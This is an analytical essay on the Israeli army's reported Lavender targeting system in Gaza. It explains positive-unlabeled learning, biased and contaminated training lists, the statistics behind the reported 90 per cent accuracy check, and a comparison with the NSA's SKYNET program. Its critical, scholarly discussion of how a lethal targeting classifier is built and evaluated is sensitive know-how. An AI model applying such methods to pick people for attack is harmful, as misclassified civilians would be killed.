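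Israeli officials had publicly claimed to have killed about 20,000 militants, more than twice the number in the database. Some of the gap may be fighters whose names the military never learned. But an intelligence source who had accompanied troops said in the same investigation that soldiers labeled people terrorists only after killing them. In December 2024, Haaretz reported a similar account from an officer in the Netzarim corridor, a strip of central Gaza that the army controlled. The officer said the military had announced killing more than 200 militants in his division's area, but intelligence had confirmed only ten of them as known Hamas operatives.

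The database was stricter than the public claims, at least in requiring a name. This doesn't show which standard Lavender's developers followed, and no published evidence links the database to Lavender. The database contains 47,653 names and Lavender marked 37,000 people, but any two attempts to list the members of the same armed groups would probably produce similar totals. The version that journalists described dates from May 2025, about a year and a half after the army began using Lavender's output wholesale, so only an earlier version could have been the seed list. Analysts could also have added people to the database because Lavender had marked them. In that case, some of the 8,900 dead "militants" would be people whom a model had classified, and comparing Lavender's results with the database would partly mean comparing the model with its own output.

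## How a model learns from a list of known members

Israel has not published Lavender's code or design. Col. Yoav's February 2023 lecture is the fullest public account of how the country's intelligence service turns a list of names into scores, although the tool he described may not be Lavender.

### From a known group to a ranked list

Yoav summed up the procedure in a single sentence, which The Jerusalem Post quotes. It breaks down into six steps:

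1. Take "original subgroups" of people the unit already knows.
2. Calculate their "close circle" of personal connections.
3. Calculate "relevant features".
4. Rank the results.
5. Determine thresholds.
6. Use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm.

The unit then used other, classified systems to locate the people it had chosen.

Suppose the known group is a missile squad of twelve men. The software lists everyone they phone or message, which might be 900 people. For each person, it counts things such as how many of the twelve he is in touch with and how many phones he has used this year. It then ranks the 900 by how closely their numbers match the squad's. An officer sets a cutoff, perhaps after the fortieth name. Moving the cutoff to the hundredth name adds 60 suspects without any new information about them.

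The 2021 tool may have scored only people in the close circle, or it may have used the circle as one feature among many. Lavender can't have had such a strict limit if it scored almost everyone in Gaza, as Abraham's sources said. The difference may be small in practice, because if 3,000 known members had 100 contacts each, their circles could include as many as 300,000 people.

Feedback from officers could greatly improve the model if they investigate the suggested names. Each name they reject after investigating gives the developers an example of a person who is not a militant, which they otherwise lack. If officers approve nearly every name, their feedback mostly reinforces the model's existing predictions.

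Yoav also said the unit updated its systems 150 times during the ten days of fighting in May 2021. He did not say whether these updates retrained the model, added data or fixed faults. If some changed the scoring, two people marked a few days apart may have been judged by different rules, and a test of one version would not fully apply to the next.

### The features in Sariel's book

Sariel's book, which does not name Lavender, suggests features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. Abraham also quotes him as wanting the machine to use as many kinds of information as possible, including photographs, social media connections and battlefield information.

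The WhatsApp feature depends on the seed list, because the software needs a list of "known" militants to count the groups a person shares with them. If the developers wrongly list a firefighter as an operative, the model can learn to give higher scores to people who live like firefighters. His colleagues can also score higher because they share the fire station's WhatsApp group with a "known militant".

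The other two features have a different weakness because war changes what they mean. Someone who moved house four times in a peaceful year may have been hiding. But on 13 October 2023 Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave for the south, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war. If the developers trained a model on pre-war records and ran it on wartime ones, it would give displaced families higher scores for behaving as fugitives had before the war. Retraining on wartime data would reduce the problem, since nearly everyone in that data would be moving. No source says which records Lavender's developers used.

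Sariel expects humans to choose the features at first. An officer can then object to a feature such as a change of address because half of Gaza has moved this month. A feature that the software later finds for itself may be a combination of call times, locations and contacts with no obvious name, which is much harder for an officer to judge. Even if the developers banned a feature such as membership of WhatsApp groups, the software could recover much of the same information from who calls whom.

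According to Sariel, this approach could let militaries create "tens of thousands of targets", while humans would still decide whether to attack each one.

### Learning without known non-members

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in Yoav's lecture as positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a model on some known members of a class, the "positives", and a large group of people whose membership is unknown. This fits the lecture slides, which show a list of known operatives and a wider population to be rated, but no list of people Israel had cleared.

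The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott describes the system differently. In *Expedient or Reckless*, he calls Lavender an example of "supervised classification", in which a human declares that a Hamas member has certain attributes and the machine finds people who match. His description is closer to a search with fixed criteria. In machine learning, the term normally means that the software derives the criteria itself from labelled examples of both classes, here militants and civilians. Abraham's sources said that Lavender learned its features from known operatives, which fits the Human Rights Watch account better than Elliott's. Elliott may still be partly right, because humans could have chosen which features the software considered.

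Human Rights Watch mistakenly describes the training data as containing "labeled (positive) and unlabeled (negative) data", as if everyone missing from the list were a known civilian. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) explain that an unlabeled example may be negative, or it may be a positive that nobody has labeled. They call the assumption that all unlabeled examples are negative the "most naive" one. Medical records are similar, since they list only diagnosed diseases, and a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it.

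Assuming that everyone not on the list is a civilian would also defeat Lavender's purpose. If Gaza had 30,000 militants and Israel knew 3,000 of them, the training data would label the other 27,000 as civilians, even though they are the people the army wanted to find.

### When the list is a random share of the members

A developer can train the model to distinguish listed people from unlisted people and still get useful results, provided he interprets the output correctly. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how. Elkan and Noto had a database of about 4,000 proteins that help to carry signals across cell membranes, and wanted to find other proteins that belonged in it. They had no list of proteins that did not belong, and reasoned that a biologist asked for one could only offer "all other proteins", which would include some of the proteins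 they were looking for.

Their solution starts from the fact that a model trained in this way estimates the probability that a person is on the list, which is lower than the probability that he is a member. Let x stand for everything recorded about a person, in other words his features. If only members are on the list, then to be on it he must be a member and someone must also have listed him:

P(on the list | x) = P(member | x) × P(on the list | member, x)

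Elkan and Noto then assume that the list is a random selection of all members. Every member has the same chance c of being on it, whatever his features, so the last term is simply c. Dividing both sides by c gives their result:

P(member | x) = P(on the list | x) / c

Suppose that Israel has listed a random tenth of all militants, so that c is 0.1. The model estimates from a man's phone records that he has a 0.08 probability of being on the list. Even a man who was certainly a militant would have a probability of only 0.1, so this man's chance of being a militant is 0.08 divided by 0.1, or 80 per cent.

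Dividing every estimate by c leaves the order of the names unchanged, so officers who only want the thousand most suspicious people don't need to know c. They do need it to work out how likely any of those people is to be a militant, and c depends on the total number of militants. If 3,000 names are on the list and Hamas has 30,000 fighters, c is 0.1 and the man's probability of being a militant is 80 per cent. If Hamas has only 15,000 fighters, c is 0.2 and his probability, based on the same phone records, is 40 per cent.

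Nobody has said whether Lavender's developers made this kind of correction, or whether a rating of 80 out of 100 meant an 80 per cent chance that the person was a member. It could have meant only that the person ranked above most others.

Elkan and Noto also suggest estimating c by holding back some of the listed members, running the model on them and averaging its estimates. In a simulation where the true value was 0.2, they got 0.1928 from 20 held-back examples. But their derivation assumes that a listed member's features show with certainty that he is a member. If militants' phone records look much like other people's, the model will give many of the held-back members low estimates, and the average will be lower than the true c. Dividing by that average then makes everyone look more likely to be a militant. If the true c were 0.1 and the developer's estimate were 0.05, a man with a 30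 per cent chance of being a militant would appear to have a 60 per cent chance.

### When some members are likelier to be listed than others

The result depends on the list being a random selection of members, and Israel's almost certainly was not, because its officers had concentrated on commanders. The chance of being listed therefore depends on x. Researchers call this chance the propensity score and write it e(x), which gives:

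P(on the list | x) = P(member | x) × e(x)

The model still estimates the left-hand side, but its output now combines the probability that someone is a militant with the probability that Israel would have noticed him if he were one. An invented example has two groups of 1,000 people. People in the first group have hundreds of contacts and several phones, as commanders do, but also as aid coordinators and traders do. People in the second group have few contacts but regularly call one squad leader.

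| | Many contacts and phones | Few contacts, one of them a squad leader |
|---|---|---|
| Militants per 1,000 people | 300 | 600 |
| Chance that a militant is listed | 25% | 2% |
| Listed people per 1,000 | 75 | 12 |
| Estimated chance of being a militant, with c = 0.1 | 75% | 12% |
| True chance | 30% | 60% |

The estimates are badly wrong, and so is the order of the list. An officer working down from the top would reach the traders and aid coordinators long before the foot soldiers.

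A model trained on a biased list can still rank people correctly. Bekker and Davis describe one such case, in which the members most easily mistaken for non-members are the least likely to be labelled. Doctors, for example, tend to miss patients with few symptoms. The estimates are then too low for the unclear cases, but the order is still right. This would apply to Lavender if analysts had listed the people whose features pointed most clearly to membership. It fits less well if they picked people for their rank, because a commander can look like a busy civilian and still be the first person Israel investigates.

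In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) write that the assumption that listed examples are selected at random is "seldom met in practice". In computer security, for example, public blocklists of malicious activity tend to contain the widely known types. Their method attaches to each listed example an estimate of how likely it is to be a real positive. The estimates can all be too high or too low, as long as they rank the examples correctly. An intelligence service could use this method if its analysts recorded how sure they were about each name.

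Their method also needs every kind of member to have some chance of being listed. If Israel had never identified a militant who avoided phones, the model would have no examples of such militants to learn from.

Another approach gives more weight to the kinds of members who are rarely listed. If a foot soldier has a 2 per cent chance of being on the list, each one who is on it stands for 50 like him, and the model should count him 50 times. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, tested a version of this on image collections in which some kinds of positives were more likely to be labelled than others. The correction raised the accuracy of four standard methods by between 3 and 8 percentage points on handwritten digits, but every method gained less than 2 points on data from Alzheimer's research, which are closer to a real problem. They also show that the mathematical limit on the ordinary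 methods' error includes a part that does not shrink as the data grow, so collecting more phone records would not by itself guarantee a better model.

Weighting depends on knowing the 2 per cent. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that such chances are usually unknown in practice and must be estimated, and that errors do the most harm when the estimates are close to zero. To estimate them for Gaza, Israeli intelligence would need to know how many foot soldiers it had missed. If B. is right that Israel did not routinely track foot soldiers, it had little basis for a figure.

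The lack of known civilians also makes the finished model hard to test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many researchers use known negatives to choose the best version of their model, which a real user of the method would not have. They propose two substitutes. One estimates accuracy but requires the developer to know what share of the population belongs to the class. The other measures how often the model ranks a listed example above an unlisted one. Both work if the listed examples are typical of all members. If the list were mostly commanders, a model could do very well on the second measure by recognising commanders and still be poor at finding other members.

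*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* adds that performance figures calculated from listed and unlisted examples are biased. It shows how to correct them using the share of positives among the unlisted examples and, if the list contains errors, the share of negatives on the list. A developer who doesn't know these shares has to investigate a sample of the people the model marks, as the Israeli army reportedly did before it approved Lavender's wider use.

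### When the list contains people who are not members

Elkan and Noto's result also requires that everyone on the list be a member. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) calls this the "No False Positive" assumption. One of Abraham's sources said Lavender's developers included civil defence workers as examples of operatives. If so, their list violated this assumption.

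An invented population of one million people illustrates this. It contains 30,000 militants, 20,000 public employees who do not fight, and 950,000 others. One feature, regular contact with ministry phone lines, occurs in 30 per cent of the militants (9,000 people), 80 per cent of the public employees (16,000) and 2 per cent of everyone else (19,000). That makes 44,000 people with the feature, or 4.4 per cent of the population.

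If the list contains only militants, chosen at random, 30 per cent of the people on it have the ministry-contact feature. That makes the feature 6.8 times as common on the list as in the population (30 divided by 4.4). If a fifth of the people on the list are instead public employees, the share with the feature rises to 40 per cent, which is 9.1 times the share in the population. The model therefore gives ministry contact more weight as a sign that someone is a militant. In the population, still only about 20 per cent of the people with the feature are militants.

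For comparison with another feature, suppose that 40 per cent of militants and 5 per cent of everyone else change phones every few months.

| | Contact with ministry lines | Frequent changes of phone |
|---|---|---|
| Militants among the people with the feature | 20% | 20% |
| How many times as common on a clean list | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| How many times as common on the contaminated list | 9.1 | 5.5 |

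The two features are about equally good evidence that someone is a militant, and a model trained on the clean list would weight them about equally. A model trained on the contaminated list would give much more weight to ministry contact, because the wrong names make this sign of government work look like stronger evidence of militancy and the sign of hiding look like weaker evidence.

Abraham's source warned of roughly this danger when he spoke about civilian communication profiles, and he thought it arose even if one believed the civil defence workers deserved to be killed. In the example, the 19,000 others in regular contact with a ministry outnumber the 16,000 employees. They might include a builder who needs permits or a woman whose husband works there. The army could remove the employees from the results by checking names against a payroll, but this would not remove people like the builder.

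How much this matters depends on how many of the names are wrong. If public employees made up 1 per cent of the list, the feature would be 6.9 times as common on it as in the population, almost the same as on the clean list. Without a figure for Lavender's list, the source's testimony indicates the direction of the error but not its size. The example also treats each feature separately. A real model combines many features, and some of them might help it to tell a clerk from a fighter. But a model trained on the contaminated list is not trained to separate them, because the developers have labelled some clerks as members.

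*Mind the Gap*, a paper on military uses of AI by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), argues that training data provide the "underlying specifications" of an AI system. Nobody has to write a definition of "operative" for a model like Lavender, because the training examples serve as one. An army lawyer could approve a careful written definition of a militant, but it would not affect the scores unless someone also removed from the list anyone who did not meet it.

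### Whether the method is fit for targeting

Human Rights Watch concludes that positive-unlabeled learning is "not an adequate tool for informing decisions about identifying lawful military targets". It argues that the algorithm generates its own criteria, which do not come from the law of war, and that the data behind them are probably biased and incomplete. It adds that outsiders cannot scrutinise the process, and that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" because so many people's status is unconfirmed.

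The usual reply is that analysts use the output only to decide where to look. Elliott, who is otherwise very critical of how Israel used Lavender, accepts that its results could be a useful starting point if the military had enough analysts to examine each of the 37,000 people. He compares this use to a specialised search engine. He also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who describe such tools as only a "very preliminary" part of targeting.

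The invented population supports the reply up to a point. An analyst who investigated 100 people at random would find about three militants, while one who investigated 100 people in regular contact with a ministry would find about 20. The feature would save the analyst a lot of work. But if the army bombed the same 100 people without investigating them, about 80 of its targets would be civilians.

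Human Rights Watch goes too far in ruling the method out even for "informing" decisions. Intelligence services also follow up anonymous tips, which are unreliable and aren't based on legal criteria. "Guesswork" is also an unfair description of the mathematics, since the method can give sound estimates when its assumptions hold. The organisation has a better argument, which is that those assumptions probably don't hold here. Elsewhere in the same document, its position is closer to the reply: it writes that a human decides separately whether to attack a recommended target, and that Israel would violate the laws of war if it acted on the tools' output "without sufficient scrutiny".

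The reply has a weakness because it assumes that an analyst can find out whether the model was right. If a computer suggests that a patient has undiagnosed diabetes, a doctor can check with a blood test, which does not depend on the records the computer used. No comparable test exists for membership of Hamas. An analyst who finds calls to a ministry and three new phones in a man's file has found the reasons for the score, and may mistake them for confirmation. To check the score properly, the analyst would need evidence the model did not use, such as a captured document or a recording of what the man said on the phone.

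If each of these checks took an hour, 100 analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days to get through 37,000 names. Abraham's sources said the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender's results about two weeks into the war.

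## The sample check behind the 90 per cent figure

Before the army gave that approval, Abraham's sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that the system had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. Until then the army had used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Based on this result, it authorised officers to adopt the system's lists wholesale.

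The sample check was a reasonable test for an army that apparently had no list of confirmed civilians. Several hundred names are enough for a useful estimate if the checkers are careful and apply the right definition. But Abraham covers the check in only a few sentences, and his sources do not explain how the staff reached their conclusions.

### Conflicting accounts of the timing

If the approval came "about two weeks into the war", it was given around 21 October 2023. That date is hard to reconcile with the account of another officer, E., who told Abraham that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than the first two weeks of the war. He said it then stopped, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If both accounts are right, the army approved Lavender's lists for mass use just as the mass strikes were ending.

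A third source contradicts E., saying that the list of people to track and bomb at home grew from several thousand to "tens of thousands" a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The ground invasion began in late October, so this source's account fits an approval given shortly before the invasion. E. may have been describing only his own unit's strikes, or may have misremembered the dates.

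B. said that in the first week of the war officers could kill up to fifteen civilians for each junior suspect marked by AI. That suggests the army was already bombing people Lavender had marked before anyone had checked the sample.

The dates determine how many strikes the 90 per cent figure could have justified. If E. is right, the army carried out most of its attacks on junior suspects before it had the result of the check. If the third source is right, most came afterwards, and the check mattered a great deal.

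### Details of the check that nobody has reported

| Missing detail | How it could affect the result |
|---|---|
| The exact size of the sample | Chance has more influence on a small sample |
| The threshold in use at the time | A higher threshold usually leaves fewer mistakes on the list |
| The evidence the checkers used | Phone records that produced a high score will tend to support it |
| Whether the checkers saw the score | A high score can sway a doubtful judgement |
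| Whether two people judged each case | Their disagreements would show how many cases were matters of opinion |
| How the checkers counted unclear cases | They could count them as correct, count them as wrong or leave them out |

The treatment of unclear cases alone could change the figure substantially. Suppose that the checkers examined 300 people, confirmed 240 as operatives, ruled out 20 and could not decide about the other 40. Lavender's accuracy would be 80 per cent if they counted the unclear cases as mistakes, 92 per cent if they left them out and 93 per cent if they counted them as correct. Unclear cases were probably common. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so analysts may have found very little in a supposed foot soldier's file.

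Andersin warns in a post for the Lieber Institute that a misleadingly high confidence score can act as an anchor, making a commander less likely to question a recommendation. The same could happen to a checker. Hiding the scores would help, but the checkers would still know that the system had marked everyone in the sample. A stricter test would mix in some people whom Lavender had not marked, without telling the checkers which were which. If the checkers then identified a third of the unmarked people as Hamas operatives, the army would know that they were too easily convinced.

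### What a sample of marked people can measure

The checkers looked only at people Lavender had marked, so they measured its precision, the share of marked people who really are operatives. At 90 per cent precision, 33,300 of 37,000 marked people would be operatives and 3,700 would not.

The check could not have measured recall, the share of all operatives whom the system marks, because the sample included none of the operatives Lavender missed. Marking 33,300 operatives would be a recall of 83 per cent if Gaza had 40,000 of them, but 56 per cent if it had 60,000, with the same list and the same 90 per cent precision.

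The check also did not measure what share of all civilians the system marked. If 40,000 people in a population of 2.3 million were operatives, 3,700 wrongly marked people would be about 0.16 per cent of civilians, or roughly one in 600. An officer could quote this figure to make the system sound almost flawless, although it describes the same 3,700 people.

These measures are easy to confuse because people call all of them "accuracy". The security writer Schneier, in *Entries Tagged "base rate"*, describes a test for sociopaths that correctly classifies 90 per cent of sociopaths and 90 per cent of everyone else. If 4 per cent of people are sociopaths, the test flags 36 sociopaths and 96 others in every 1,000 people tested, so only about 27 per cent of the people it flags are sociopaths. Ignoring how rare the condition is when interpreting such a test is called the base rate fallacy.

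Lavender's 90 per cent figure measures precision, because the checkers counted mistakes among the people on the list. It can't mean that the system was wrong about 10 per cent of Gaza's civilians, since it would then have marked more than 225,000 of them, six times as many people as were on the whole list at its peak. Precision already takes the rarity of militants into account, so critics who invoke the base rate fallacy directly against the figure are mistaken.

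Measuring recall would have been much more work. In the example with 40,000 operatives, Lavender would have missed 6,700, who would make up 0.3 per cent of the people it did not mark. A random sample of 300 unmarked people would contain about one missed operative, so the checkers would have had to investigate thousands of people to get a decent estimate. An army that wanted more targets quickly also had less interest in measuring recall, since missing operatives would let some fighters escape attack, whereas low precision would mean bombing the wrong people.

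### How many mistakes 90 per cent implies

A different random sample from the same list would probably have given a slightly different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples. If the checkers found 270 correct identifications among 300 people, the Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a range of about 86 to 93 per cent. If the rate for all 37,000 names fell within that range, the list would contain roughly 2,600 to 5,100 mistakes.

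"Several hundred" could also mean a smaller or larger sample:

| Sample | Correct | 95% interval | Mistakes among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% | 2,400–5,500 |
| 300 | 270 | 86–93% | 2,600–5,100 |
| 800 | 720 | 88–92% | 3,000–4,500 |

The sample size therefore makes only a modest difference. Under any of these assumptions, the army could expect thousands of people to be on the list by mistake.

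The Lieber Institute post also concludes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians, but it treats 37,000 as a minimum that Lavender reached within six weeks. Abraham calls the number a peak and gives no date for it. Officers later lowered the threshold, which would normally raise the error rate, so the checkers' result may not apply to the list when it was longest.

The number of mistakes also differs from the number of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. Before a strike, officers checked that the target was a man, so they would have removed some of the women whom Lavender had marked by mistake. If the sample included women, the error rate among the targets the army bombed could therefore have been a little below 10 per cent. But each mistaken strike on a home could also kill the man's family, whom the error rate does not count.

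### What the checkers counted as correct

The confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. It assumes that the checkers judged every case correctly, which requires a sound reference standard, meaning the definition and evidence they used to judge the system's output.

Abraham words the definition in two ways. When he describes the check, he writes that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying an individual's "affiliation with Hamas". Later, he writes that the army knew in advance that 10 per cent of the human targets "were not members of the Hamas military wing at all". A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is arguably affiliated with Hamas but not a member of its military wing, so the checkers would have had to count him as a correct identification under the first wording and a mistake under the second.

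Suppose a sample of 300 consisted of 240 fighters, 30 civil employees of the Hamas government and 30 people with no connection to Hamas.

| | Affiliated with Hamas | Member of the military wing |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 270 | 240 |
| Counted as mistakes | 30 | 60 |
| Precision | 90% | 80% |
| Mistakes among 37,000 at this rate | 3,700 | 7,400 |

The two columns describe the same system and the same people under different definitions. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 75 to 84 per cent for the narrow definition and from 86 to 93 per cent for the wide one, so the two do not overlap. The choice of definition could therefore affect the result more than chance variation in the sample.

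It is unclear which definition the checkers used. Abraham's first wording comes closer to describing the check, while the second explains what he took the result to mean. He may have used the two phrases interchangeably. Elsewhere he puts "errors" in quotation marks and says the system makes "what are regarded as" errors in about 10 per cent of cases, so he seems to have known that somebody had to decide what counted as one. If the checkers used the army's wider definition of an operative, the 90 per cent would include some police officers and civil defence workers.

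Checkers cannot discover a mistake in the definition of an operative if they use the same definition as the people who made the training labels. If both groups counted rescue workers as operatives, the checkers would count the model as correct whenever it marked a rescue worker, and its result would look better the more closely it reproduced the developers' mistake.

Shared files cause a similar problem even when the definition is sound. Suppose an informant wrongly told Israeli intelligence that a phone belonged to a brigade commander. The developers put the phone's owner on the seed list, and Lavender gives a high score to his business partner, who calls him every day. The checker sees daily calls to a "brigade commander" in the partner's file and confirms that the partner is an operative. The check then counts an innocent man as a correct identification, even though neither the developers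 nor the checker was careless.

The checkers therefore probably found some kinds of mistakes more easily than others. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked a resident who had the same name and nickname as an operative. A careful analyst could often spot this by comparing the two men's ages or addresses in the files. If the file was wrong, the same analyst would usually have no reason to doubt it. In the invented sample of 300, if 60 people were not fighters and the checkers missed half of them because of misleading files, they would report 90 per cent when the true figure was 80.

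Thin files could also have made the system look worse than it was. If Lavender marked a real fighter about whom Israeli intelligence had recorded almost nothing, a strict checker might have counted him as a mistake. If this happened to 15 fighters in a sample of 300, a true precision of 95 per cent would appear as 90 per cent. The reported figure could therefore be too low, though the shared definition and files make an overestimate more likely, because they bias the checkers towards agreeing with the system.

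The check may also have missed mistakes about phones. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home. A checker who asked only whether the person named in the file belonged to Hamas would have counted such a case as correct. The 15 per cent margin of error that an interviewee in *NAZA* gave for phone numbers may refer to such cases. If 15 per cent of the phones belonged to other people, and these mistakes were in addition to the 10 per cent, 76.5 per cent of the marked phones would lead to a person affiliated with Hamas (0.9 × 0.85). But the two figures may include some of the same mistakes, and nobody has published enough detail to tell.

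To test the labels as well as the model, the army would have needed checkers who worked from a written legal definition and from evidence that neither the labellers nor the model had used. No source says the checkers did this.

### The American SKYNET test

The best-documented test of a comparable system was of a US National Security Agency (NSA) program for finding al-Qaeda couriers from the records of mobile phones in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces NSA slides, dated June 2012, that describe the program. It compared about 55 million phones with those of a few known couriers, using 80 features such as how often a phone moved between cell towers.

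The NSA had only seven known examples, which the slides list as pairs of phone numbers and SIM identifiers. Popular Science, in *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, calls them "seven known terrorists", though one courier could have used several pairs.

The NSA tested the program on each of the seven pairs in turn. It trained the model on the other six pairs and a random group of Pakistani phones, then checked how highly the model scored the pair left out. It also scored 100,000 random phones and assumed that none of them belonged to a courier. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* calls these "civilian records", although nobody had investigated their owners. However, couriers were so rare in the population that the assumption probably made little difference.

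The slides then give the false alarm rate, the share of random phones the model wrongly flagged, at a threshold that missed half of the known couriers.

| Version of the program | False alarm rate | Equivalent among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier, using all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

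A random forest is a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. Popular Science calculates the 99,000 false alarms in the middle row but leaves out the NSA's later, much better result. That result is less certain than it looks, because 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is only eight phones.

The other half of the test used even fewer examples, only seven, so the NSA could not reliably estimate the program's recall, the share of couriers it would find. If it found four of the seven, the 95 per cent interval for its recall would run from about 25 to 84 per cent. The NSA also tried several versions of the program on the same seven pairs, and a chart in the copy of the slides released by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015) compares six of them. When researchers pick the best of several versions using so few examples, part of its success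 is usually luck.

The NSA found its extra training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. The model also recognised couriers partly by their travel, so it was partly learning the staff's own idea of how a courier travels. *SKYNET courier detection via machine learning*, the ACLU's copy of the slides, includes a table of results with the extra examples. The false alarm rate fell, but the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the known couriers appear nearer the top of the list, also fell, from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

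The NSA's test of SKYNET estimated how many couriers the program missed and how many ordinary phones it flagged. Unlike Lavender's test, it did not estimate what share of the program's flags were correct. That share depends on how many couriers there were. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers and the best version of the program found half of them, it would flag 50 couriers' phones and 4,400 others, a precision of about 1 per cent.

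In the earlier example, Lavender's false alarm rate of roughly 0.16 per cent would have been about 20 times that of SKYNET's best version. Lavender's precision could still be 90 per cent, as reported, because its targets were far more common. There were tens of thousands of militants among 2.3 million people, compared with a few dozen couriers among 55 million phones for SKYNET. The base rate fallacy is therefore a much stronger objection to SKYNET than to Lavender.

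SKYNET also shows how checking results against an existing record can make a mistake look like a success. The slides name Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad, as the owner of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Privacy SOS quotes The Intercept's report that the US government had labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and put him on a watch list. Zaidan denied belonging to al-Qaeda, and a reporter who travels to interview militants may move around the country much as a courier does. But a checker who compared the program's results with the watch list would have counted him as a correct match.

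The NSA ran a similar check on the 500 highest-scoring phones. It had already selected 21 of them for surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and took this as a sign that it was "on the right track". This is decent evidence that the program found phones that interested the NSA, but not that the NSA was right to be interested in them. It also does not explain the other 479.

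### The dispute among statisticians

In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica examined the slides. The blog post *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) quotes the site's suggestion that many of the people the United States killed based on phone metadata may have been innocent. Ars Technica also quoted Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who called the NSA's method "ridiculously optimistic".

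Ball's harshest criticism, reported by Popular Science, was that the assessment was worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records. The slides show that it did not do this with the seven couriers, because it held out each pair before testing the model on it. It is unclear from the slides whether the NSA also kept the random phones used for training separate from those used for testing. If it did not, the false alarm rates would be too low.

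Ball was more measured in his comments for the SC Magazine article *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people*. He said that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training set was too small and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate. The slides support these criticisms. Jim Treinen, an executive at the security company ProtectWise, agreed in the same article that so few examples risked making the results "overly optimistic". He also expected human analysts to make the final decisions.

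The main objection to Ars Technica's account is that nobody had shown that the United States used SKYNET to choose whom to kill. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* credits Martin Robbins, who wrote about the affair in the Guardian, with raising this question, and says such a program was more likely one of several sources available to analysts. The death toll supports Robbins's objection. According to Popular Science, American drone strikes had killed about 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 false alarms that one version of the program would have produced. The NSA also called its results preliminary.

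The American slides describe SKYNET's test in detail but do not establish what happened to the people it flagged, whereas Abraham's sources describe in detail what the army did with Lavender's output but say very little about the system's test. Nathan Wood, Scott Robbins and their co-authors warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticism of one military system does not always apply to another. SKYNET's low precision is therefore no evidence that Lavender's was low. The comparison is more useful for showing what an intelligence agency can record about a test: the number of known cases, the procedure, the assumptions and several measures of error.

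### Whether a measured error rate beats human judgement

Some of Abraham's sources defended the army's reliance on the check. B. said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, he said, while "the machine did it coldly". A second officer argued that it was worth spending an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, because in war "there is no time to incriminate every target".

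Human analysts also misidentify people, and no one has published an error rate for Israeli officers who incriminated targets by hand. If grieving, exhausted officers were wrong about 25 per cent of the men they named, replacing them with a system that was wrong about 10 per cent would spare innocent people. The law does not obviously forbid the use of probabilities either. Just Security argues that there is no particular reason to treat a program's output differently from an informant's tip, which may also be wrong, and that what matters is how much weight people give the output.

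But officers relied almost entirely on this evidence. One source said that under the protocol, even if you do not know that the machine is right in a particular case, "you know that statistically it's fine". However, the chance that a person on the list is an operative can vary widely even when the average is 90 per cent. Suppose the checkers divided their 300 people into three groups of 100 by score and found 98 operatives in the top group, 93 in the middle and 79 at the bottom. The average would still be 90 per cent, but about one in five people in the bottom group would be on the list by mistake. By investigating only that group, the army could have caught 21 of the 30 mistakes with a third of the work.

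The soldiers' anger also influenced the machine more than B. suggests. A model has no emotions, but it applies a vengeful rule as consistently as a careful one, and people chose the threshold, the definition of an operative and the number of civilians they were willing to kill. B. himself described the mood after 7 October as "painful and vindictive", and said that commanders shouted at officers to bring them more targets.

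To support the defenders' claim, the army would have had to test its officers too. It could have asked some of them to name suspected junior militants by the old method, under wartime conditions, and mixed those names with Lavender's. Investigators who did not know where each name came from could then have judged them all by the same definition, using evidence that had been available to neither the officers nor the model. They would have needed about 700 names from each source to reliably tell an error rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent, or about 200 from each to tell 10 per cent from 20 per cent.

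The army would also have had to compare the number of mistakes, because a faster method can make more of them even with a lower error rate. If officers named 500 people and were wrong about 20 per cent, they would put 100 innocent people on the list. At a 10 per cent error rate, Lavender's 37,000 names would include 3,700 innocent people. The defenders could correctly reply that a list of 500 would leave most of Hamas's fighters untouched, but they would then be defending the larger campaign rather than the machine's accuracy.

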